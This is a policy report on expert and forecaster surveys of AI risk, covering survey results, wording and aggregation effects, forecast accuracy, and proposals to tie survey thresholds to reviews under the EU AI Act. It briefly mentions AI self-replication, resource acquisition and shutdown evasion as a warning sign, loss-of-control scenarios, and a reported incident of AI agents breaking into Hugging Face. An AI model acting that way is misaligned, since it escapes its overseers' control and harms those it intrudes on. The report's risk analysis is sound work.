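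The experts gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, but both figures are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert thought only 80 per cent likely. Without that condition, the date by which AGI is as likely as not, by their estimates, falls somewhere in the late 2050s.

The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" like electricity, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10, which Silver reserves for events like the rise of humans. The 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier now expected AI to be more important, and the superforecasters' forecasts had risen about twice as much as the experts'.

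A technology could reach level 10 by curing every disease or by killing everyone, so these answers are weak evidence of how dangerous respondents expect AI to be. Among experts, 57.5 per cent expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about harm directly in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using the Delphi method. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds let people correct answers based on a misunderstood definition. But participants can also move towards the group's answer without learning anything, and busy experts tend to drop out before the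 last round.

A total of 272 experts took part in three survey rounds in late 2025. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 per cent probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

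The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe if nothing changes. The highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 per cent for concentration of power. With pragmatic efforts, the experts put the first two at about 12 per cent and concentration of power at 11 per cent, and they put none of the 24 below 5 per cent.

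These figures are alarming, but the definition of catastrophe is very broad. Hurricane Katrina did roughly $125 billion of damage in 2005, and an AI failure that did as much would count. Many of the experts may have been thinking more of financial losses than of deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede this, and add that the thresholds for different kinds of harm might not be equivalent. In an earlier forecasting tournament, where an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe, estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent.

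The risks are also not independent, and some overlap. An AI that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the risks as if they were independent, which for eighteen risks of 10 per cent each would make at least one catastrophe about 85 per cent likely.

The study is more useful for comparing risks and for its findings on who should deal with them. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to governments, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models, and considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

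### Two surveys of researchers' attitudes

Two other recent surveys seem to contradict each other. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most are not preoccupied with extinction. A year later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

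A researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still want to slow AI development because of cyberattacks or job losses, or because even a small chance of extinction seems too high. Opinions may also have shifted after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show how much opinion has changed.

### Earlier surveys

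Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported one of the first surveys to cover both the timing of advanced AI and its dangers. In 2012 and 2013 they sent questionnaires to four groups, and 170 of about 550 people replied. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that "high-level machine intelligence", able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would exist by some year between 2040 and 2050. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that its long-run effect would be an existential catastrophe.

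#### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, then began surveying researchers who had published at the leading machine learning conferences. In 2016, 352 of them responded, or 21 per cent of those contacted. In 2022, 738 responded, or 17 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 responses, or 15 per cent.

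The 2023 survey put the question about extinction in three ways, each to a different random group:

- What is the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity? The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.
- What is the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome? The median was 10 per cent and the mean 19.4 per cent.
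- What is the probability that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? The median was 5 per cent and the mean 14.4 per cent.

The medians for the first two questions were the same in 2022. The 2016 survey instead asked how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be, and respondents' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" result, such as extinction, was also 5 per cent.

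Expected dates moved much more. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in 2022 and to 2047 in 2023, a shift of 13 years in the year that included ChatGPT's release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 date and the 2050 date that LEAP experts gave in 2026 were both 24 years away, which fits that habit, but the 2016 date was 45 years away.

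#### Experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts, including 32 AI specialists, and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance of various disasters. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent.

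The Forecasting Research Institute tried again to narrow the gap with a smaller group of 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. About eight weeks of discussion made little difference. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator discovering that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this happens would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

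The two sides' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast things would go wrong and how bad they would get.

| Survey | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe, no deadline | 18% (mean) |
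| AI Impacts, 2016 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Tournament, 2022: AI specialists | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar by 2030, from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (mean) |

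### Who answers

About 85 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried the profession is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey leaned towards an alarmist view.

Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Based on the lower figure, the share of all the researchers contacted who hold that view could in theory be anywhere from about 6 per cent, if everyone who did not reply would have given a smaller chance, to 91 per cent, if they would all have given at least 10 per cent.

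The truth is very unlikely to be at either extreme. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations were too vague about the topic to give people worried about extinction a special reason to accept. Specialists in AI safety were a small share of respondents, and the differences between respondents and non-respondents were too small to explain the headline medians. This is good evidence against a large bias, although researchers who find such surveys silly may have ignored the invitation whatever it said.

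The choice of experts probably matters more. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, people who had attended conferences on AGI gave a 24 per cent chance of existential catastrophe on average, while a group drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 8 per cent. About 42 per cent of the experts in the 2022 tournament, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. People who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, so a panel of risk specialists will tend to be worried. But excluding them would remove the people who have thought about the question most.

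It is also unclear who counts as an expert on AI risk. A computer scientist who trains language models has no special knowledge of how a pandemic spreads or how an army responds to a false alarm. Saeri and colleagues partly dealt with this by having people rate only the risks they knew about. Specialists weren't always more worried than the experts as a whole. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when all the experts chose their main concerns, but 20th in the severity ratings from those who knew the subject.

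Some results also depend on very few people. Only five AI specialists answered the tournament's question about when AGI would arrive. Eight experts and ten superforecasters took part in a pilot study on how AI might speed up AI research, published by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. With groups this small, replacing one or two participants could noticeably change the median.

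### How the question is put

The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was twice as high for extinction through a loss of control of AI as for extinction from AI in general. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. AI Impacts assigned the three versions of its question at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning a loss of control helped people picture the disaster.

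Wording affected the dates even more. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same odds for every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

One LEAP question described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which the institute first presented as a 23 per cent chance. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that these are different. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report,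 but the news site Aigazine had reported that experts were putting "23% odds" on rapid progress.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to the survey's scenarios because even the slow one assumed a lot of progress. Someone who expected AI to stall had no suitable option, and might have taken the slow scenario as a hint about what informed people consider the minimum. A survey should not rule out an answer in advance, even though progress since then has been fast enough that few people would now choose a slower scenario.

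The answer format can affect estimates more than any other factor. The same critique cites an experiment, published by the institute in 2023, in which people estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5 per cent among those who answered in per cent, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. With eight billion people alive, the first median implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530.

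Neither figure is the "true" belief. On a percentage scale, people who think something is very unlikely tend to write 1 or 5 because these look small, whereas the lightning example leads them to think in millions. The participants were members of the public, and specialists who work with probabilities every day are presumably less easily swayed. But many of the AI researchers who answered "5 per cent" had probably never tried to choose between 5 per cent, 0.5 per cent and 0.05 per cent.

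### Mean or median

A few high answers can raise the mean far above what a typical respondent believes. Suppose ten researchers give the chance of extinction as 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, but the mean is 16.4 per cent, and the three highest answers account for most of it. The 2023 survey had almost exactly this median and mean, so a headline writer could accurately report that AI researchers put the risk at either one in twenty or one in six.

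The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how high the estimates above it are. If the researcher who said 80 per cent had said 11 instead, the median would be the same. The mean reflects these high estimates, but it is also affected by carelessly entered numbers. The figures from Saeri and colleagues are means, so comparing them with a median from AI Impacts makes the Delphi experts look more worried than they are. The fairest single-page summary would give both the mean and the median, along with the share of people who gave less than 1 per cent and the share who gave more than 10.

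### How forecasts of AI milestones turned out

Surveys also include short-term forecasts, which can be checked against what happened. In recent years most forecasters, including most experts, have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Mathematics is the clearest case of experts underestimating AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. One question was when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced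 a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

The LEAP experts did somewhat better in summer 2025. Their question, quoted in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. They put the chance at 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The result doesn't prove them wrong, since events with a 20 per cent chance sometimes happen, but they had thought it more likely to come in the 2030s than in the 2020s. A similar question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so it can stay open long after LEAP's is settled.

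Other forecasters were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals recruited through social media and a newsletter, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their predictions were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, too low for a cybersecurity test and slightly too high for a programming test.

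The best-known forecast to err in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts it at 70 to 90 per cent.

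| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 (AI Impacts, 2016) | Achieved by about 2023 |
| Solving a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (AI Impacts, December 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (421 forecasters) | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) score, end of 2025 | 62% (421 forecasters) | 82% |
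| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) score, end of 2025 | 88% (421 forecasters) | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (421 forecasters) | $30.4 billion |
| Longest software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The last row measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The model that reached 3.1 hours appeared in the results before the LEAP survey closed. Soon after an earlier wave ended, a model matched the median expert's 2030 forecast for a coding test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

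Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd has long argued that AGI could come soon and might be inclined to notice evidence for it, but he also lists his own mistakes, including giving only a 7 per cent chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one.

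Company leaders have a relatively good forecasting record despite their financial interest in promising a lot, which counts against sceptics who dismiss their forecasts as self-interested. But they see their own models months before anyone else, which would help with short-term forecasts even if they had no special insight into the distant future.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most correctly expected no large effect on national income or employment by now. Models can pass a test long before businesses work out how to use them.

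### From milestones to catastrophe

A forecaster who correctly predicts a test score may still be very bad at predicting a catastrophe, because the score concerns only the first of several steps. For Heron to cause a catastrophe, it would need dangerous abilities. Someone would then have to misuse them, or Heron would have to pursue a goal that its maker never intended. The safeguards would also have to fail, as would the hospitals, police and governments that tried to contain the damage.

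The 421 forecasters were much less reliable on other questions than on benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, and their forecast for the number of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem was more than three times the actual figure. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later.

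The 2022 tournament allows a more direct check because some of its questions have come due. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and their accuracy had no clear relation to how likely they thought extinction was. A government therefore can't use their record to choose between the 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent estimates.

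Waiting won't do much to show which estimate is right either. A 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.04 per cent a year, so another year without extinction is almost equally likely whether the 3 per cent or the 0.38 per cent is right. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 70 per cent of the days when they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way because humanity can go extinct only once, and nobody would survive to compare the outcome with the forecasts.

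The errors on milestones still matter for risk estimates. Anyone who thought extinction unlikely because powerful AI was many decades away now has a good reason to raise their estimate, or at least to expect the danger sooner. People who expected powerful AI soon but trusted institutions to control it have no such reason, because no benchmark has tested those institutions. Researchers can distinguish the two groups if a survey asks for the reasons behind each estimate, as LEAP and the Delphi study do.

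### Whether rough numbers are better than none

In September 2026 a senior safety researcher at Anthropic wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 per cent. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objected that no data support such figures and that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. The objection is right about one person's estimate, which mainly reflects how worried that person is.

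Defenders of surveys reply that the alternative is usually a guess that nobody has written down. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes LEAP's founders, who complain that earlier surveys collected opinions but rarely quantified them fully, "hampering policy guidance and evaluation". If a minister lets Heron's next model launch untested, she has in effect decided that the risk is too small to justify a test. If her advisers write "1 per cent" instead of "we consider the risk acceptable", others can ask where the figure came from, compare it with other estimates and see whether it changes when new evidence arrives.

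This is a convincing argument for asking experts, and for asking the same people repeatedly, but it does not make their answers precise. A rise in the median from 5 to 6 per cent between two surveys could easily come from a different sample or different wording, but governments should want to know if a panel moved from 1 to 10 per cent on an unchanged question. The disagreement is also informative. After months of debate, well-informed people's estimates of the probability of the same event still differed more than a hundredfold, so any official who quotes a single figure for the risk of extinction leaves out most of what the surveys found.

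## How regular surveys could feed into policy

Central banks regularly ask outside economists for forecasts, knowing that many of the forecasts will be wrong. The American survey of professional forecasters began in 1968, the Bank of England's in 1996 and the European Central Bank's (ECB) in 1999. Governments could survey experts on AI risk in the same way, asking the same people the same questions several times a year, and promise in advance to respond to the results. Much of what they would need already exists, but no government appears to have tied a policy to the results of such a survey.

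### What central banks have learned

Each quarter an average of 58 forecasters tell the ECB what they expect for inflation, growth and unemployment. They give a single figure for each, assign probabilities to ranges around it, and can add their reasons. The results go to the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, and the ECB publishes them on the working day after the Council meets. The Council therefore sees the answers before the public does, but can't suppress them.

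The survey has been useful without being especially accurate. Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues, in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, found that its forecasts were about as good as those of the ECB and the national central banks. The forecasters badly underestimated inflation from 2020 to 2022. But early in the pandemic they gave the ECB an idea of the likely damage before official statistics were available, and their answers later helped it reword its inflation target. The ECB published this assessment of its own survey, so the praise calls for some caution, but anyone can check the forecasts against the statistics.

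The forecasters the ECB surveys also seem overconfident, because actual results fall too often in ranges they considered unlikely. This is discouraging for surveys of AI experts, because the ECB's respondents forecast for a living and soon learn how wrong they were, while AI experts asked about a disaster in 2050 get no such practice.

About 80 per cent of the error in the one-year inflation forecasts came from wrong assumptions about things like oil prices and exchange rates. An AI survey should therefore ask what its experts assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) does this by asking LEAP's experts about worlds with slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow world, the median expert saw a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The figure for the rapid world was 10 per cent. If a later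 survey gave higher figures for both worlds, a minister would know that the experts had become more worried about AI itself, not just that they expected it sooner.

### A full survey cycle

The organiser first chooses the panel. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends that a panel on biological weapons include biosecurity experts, people who know such weapons well enough to judge whether a threat is realistic, and people who work on defences. Cybersecurity experts can base their estimates on decades of recorded break-ins, but this panel must reason about attacks that have never happened, so its members need more training in estimating probabilities.

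The panel also needs rules for replacing members who leave. Nobody has answered every round of the ECB's survey, and Allayioti and colleagues calculate that, without new recruits, its active panel of about 75 would have shrunk to around 50.

The next step is to write the questions, each with a deadline and an exact description of what counts. In spring 2026 LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030. The American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable came two days after the survey closed, but they did not count because the models had already been released. If a policy had depended on that question, officials could have spent weeks arguing over whether the controls restricted an "initial" release.

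Experts then answer in several rounds and give their reasons, as in a Delphi study. This takes time, but 214 of the 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues completed all three rounds. The reasons can be more useful than the numbers. LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt, but some expected smaller accidents to make governments act before a huge one happened. A minister may be better placed than any computer scientist to judge whether her own government would act after a smaller accident.

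The organiser combines the answers by a method announced beforehand and publishes the full spread. Under guidance used by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, earthquake specialists are likewise meant to represent the "center, body, and range" of informed opinion. More discussion is unlikely to make the spread disappear. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument in the 2022 tournament barely moved either side.

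Finally, the results go to a body that must respond, because officials could otherwise ignore them whenever they are inconvenient. The British government, for example, must by law reply to its climate advisers' yearly progress report. For AI, a ministry might have 60 days to say publicly what it will do about the results or why it will do nothing.

### Why the questions should stay the same

Any figure from a survey depends partly on how the question is worded, as the AI Impacts results on extinction show. Repeating the question in the same words removes much of this problem. If the wording doubles everyone's answers, it probably does so in both rounds, so a rise from 4 to 8 per cent still means that people have become more worried.

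Repeated surveys should also compare the same people, because newcomers can raise the median even if nobody has changed their mind. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's importance by 2040, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore compared only people who had answered both times. The experts' average rose from level 7.86 to 8.06. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15 per cent moved up and 11 per cent moved down by more than a level. A headline saying that experts now expect more from AI would be true, but it would omit that most participants had barely moved and a few had lowered their forecasts.

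When a survey is repeated, people may stick to their last answer to look consistent. Questions can also become outdated, since one written in 2025 may describe a test that every model passes by 2027. When a question has to change, the organiser can include both the old and new versions in one round, so that readers can tell how much of the difference in answers comes from the wording.

### Five experts and a 10 per cent trigger

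Suppose a law requires a government to review its AI policy whenever a panel puts the chance of a particular disaster at 10 per cent or more. The panel's five experts answer 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 per cent.

The median is 5 per cent, but the mean is much higher:

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 50) ÷ 5 = 66.1 ÷ 5 = 13.2 per cent

Forecasters sometimes use a third method, the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability *p* into odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiply the five experts' odds together, take the fifth root, and convert the result back into a probability.

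| Answer | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001001 |
| 1% | 0.010101 |
| 5% | 0.052632 |
| 10% | 0.111111 |
| 50% | 1 |

The product of the five odds is about 0.0000000591, and its fifth root is 0.0358. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.0358 ÷ 1.0358, or about 3.5 per cent.

Only the mean reaches 10 per cent, so a rule based on the median would not force a review. If the law referred to "the panel's estimate", officials who wanted a review would quote the mean and their opponents would quote the median, and both figures would be accurate. The law must therefore specify how answers will be combined before the survey begins.

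The method of combining answers determines whose opinion matters most. If the most worried expert had said 90 per cent instead of 50, the mean would rise to 21.2 per cent, the geometric mean of odds would rise only to 5.3 per cent, and the median would stay the same. If the least worried expert had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.9 per cent, while the mean and median would hardly change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the others said.

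The mean is the natural choice for a government that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. But it lets one expert force a review by answering 33.9 per cent or more, if the other four answers stay the same. A rule based on the median requires at least three of the five to say 10 per cent or more, so two seriously alarmed specialists could not trigger a review on their own.

A head count avoids both problems. The law could require a review when at least a third of the panel puts the chance at 10 per cent or more. In this example two of the five do, so the review would take place, and the expert who said 50 per cent would count no more than the one who said 10. This seems the best rule for a review, because a review costs little and should happen when a large minority of specialists sees a serious danger. The law should also set the minimum number of answers for a valid round, so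 that nobody can prevent a review by persuading colleagues not to reply.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

All these rules treat the experts as equally good. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, and should be 90 per cent sure that the truth lies between the low and the high one. Once the answers are known, the organiser checks whether the truth fell inside each expert's ranges about as often as it should have. Narrower ranges earn a higher score, so experts can't do well by always giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by the narrowness score.

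Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They calculated the experts' weights from about 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke was testing his own method, but he has published the data.

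Weighting experts' answers helps partly because many experts misjudge how much they know. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in an earlier set of 33 studies were statistically accurate.

Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. Averaging the experts' middle figures gave 533, but combining their full ranges and then taking the middle gave a figure close to 200. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging middle figures was 46 per cent larger than from combining full ranges with equal weights, and 65 per cent larger than from combining them with Cooke's weights. A government that lacks the resources for test questions should still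 ask for ranges whenever it wants a quantity, such as the number of hospitals that AI-assisted criminals will attack next year.

Scientists used Cooke's method to advise on the eruption that began on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in 1995. The method suits volcanoes because they keep producing events that show which experts were right. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding", since someone has to find good test questions for every field.

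Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions could work for near-term harm from AI. The FBI recorded almost $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected between $25 billion and $31 billion for 2026, depending on how fast AI advances. Each expert's forecast can be compared with the FBI's figure for 2026. But no test question resembles human extinction, and accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk. Weighting extinction estimates by accuracy on cybercrime would therefore make the result look more scientific without making it more reliable.

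In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that even the median did not beat a formula that just extended the current trend. A survey should print that trend beside the experts' answers so that readers can see what the experts add.

### Four uses, from weakest to strongest

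| Use | Possible home | What exists | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background to an assessment | The UN Panel's yearly report | The report and public survey results | The same questions in every edition |
| Early warning | The AI Act's scientific panel | Its power to send alerts and request information | Regular checks for sudden changes in expert opinion |
| Review trigger | Article 112 of the AI Act | Reviews on fixed dates | An early review when answers pass a threshold |
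| Input to a safety standard | The EU's code of practice | Companies' own risk estimates | A common method and a numerical limit |

#### Background to an assessment

The easiest step would be for the UN Panel to include a few pages in each yearly report on how experts' answers had changed. The Panel summarises other people's research, so another organisation would have to run the survey. LEAP could supply the figures at first, but it is a three-year project that began in 2025, and it may end just as its comparisons become most useful. A survey series intended to inform governments needs longer-term funding. Governments would also be free to ignore these pages, like the rest of the report.

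#### Early warning

A sudden change in expert opinion could prompt the EU's scientific panel to investigate. Suppose the share of cybersecurity experts who expect an AI-assisted attack to shut down a national power grid within a year rises from 5 to 25 per cent between two survey rounds. The panel couldn't send a qualified alert on that basis alone, because an alert must concern a particular model. But if the experts' written reasons showed that most of them were worried about one model, Heron, a third of the panel's members could ask the Commission to demand information from its maker.

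The EU has already discussed something similar. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to use forecasts when they analyse risks, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce of companies that signed the code has considered combining their estimates of when models might reach dangerous levels of ability. The taskforce's next meeting, on 17 July 2026, focused on other subjects, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. An industry forecast would be useful because the companies see their models first, but it would need an independent panel's forecast alongside it.

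#### A review trigger

An amendment to the AI Act could require the Commission to start one of its scheduled reviews early if, for example, a third of an independent panel put the chance of a specified disaster within five years at 10 per cent or more. The Commission could also promise to do this without a change in the law, but a later Commission could drop the promise. The international institution that Finland and Norway want could have a similar rule for convening its members.

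The Bank of England works under a rule of this kind. When inflation is more than one percentage point away from its 2 per cent target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. The Bank still decides what interest rate to set. But the governor had to write several letters while inflation was high in 2022 and 2023, and letters sent every few months can become routine. The threshold for triggering an AI review should therefore be high enough that reviews remain unusual.

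Unlike inflation figures, survey answers are opinions rather than measurements. They seem a sufficient reason to make officials reconsider a policy, since an unnecessary review wastes only a few months of their time. Stronger action, such as withdrawing a model, should also require evidence about the model itself.

#### An input to a safety standard

American aviation guidance sets a numerical safety standard, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a way to produce comparable figures for AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They break a danger into steps, estimate the risk without AI, and ask experts how much an AI model with a given test score would change each step. They then run many simulations to find the range of possible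 harm.

Suppose 40 criminal groups each make 25 attempts a year to break into hospitals, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs €500,000. The yearly damage is 40 × 25 × 0.02 × €500,000, or €10 million. Experts look at the AI model Heron's score on a hacking test and estimate that 3 per cent of attempts would succeed with the model's help, which raises the damage to €15 million. If the regulator's limit is €12 million, Heron needs better safeguards before it can go on sale.

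But the experts will probably disagree. If their estimates of the success rate range from 2.2 to 5 per cent, the damage could be between €11 million and €25 million, and Heron either meets the limit or exceeds it twice over. As with the five experts, the standard has to specify in advance which figure counts. A cautious regulator might require that even a fairly pessimistic estimate stay below the limit.

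Nuclear regulators have used expert judgement in this way for decades. US rules require anyone choosing a reactor site to analyse the uncertainty in earthquake estimates, and in 1997 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published advice on using expert judgement to do so. It also has a general manual, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*. AI systems become more capable every few months, so an AI standard would need fresh estimates much more often than a reactor site does.

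Good estimates are expensive, and few people understand both AI and, say, pathogens. Murray and colleagues therefore explore using language models as additional estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to test this idea but worried about how little evidence there was that it works. A regulator should be very reluctant to let AI models help decide how dangerous AI models are. The regulator would also be wise to start with cybercrime, where it can compare the estimates with actual losses each year.

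### The Global AI Observatory

In July 2023, *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that could have run such a survey. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, an American non-profit, published the proposal and included it in a submission to the UN's technology envoy that September.

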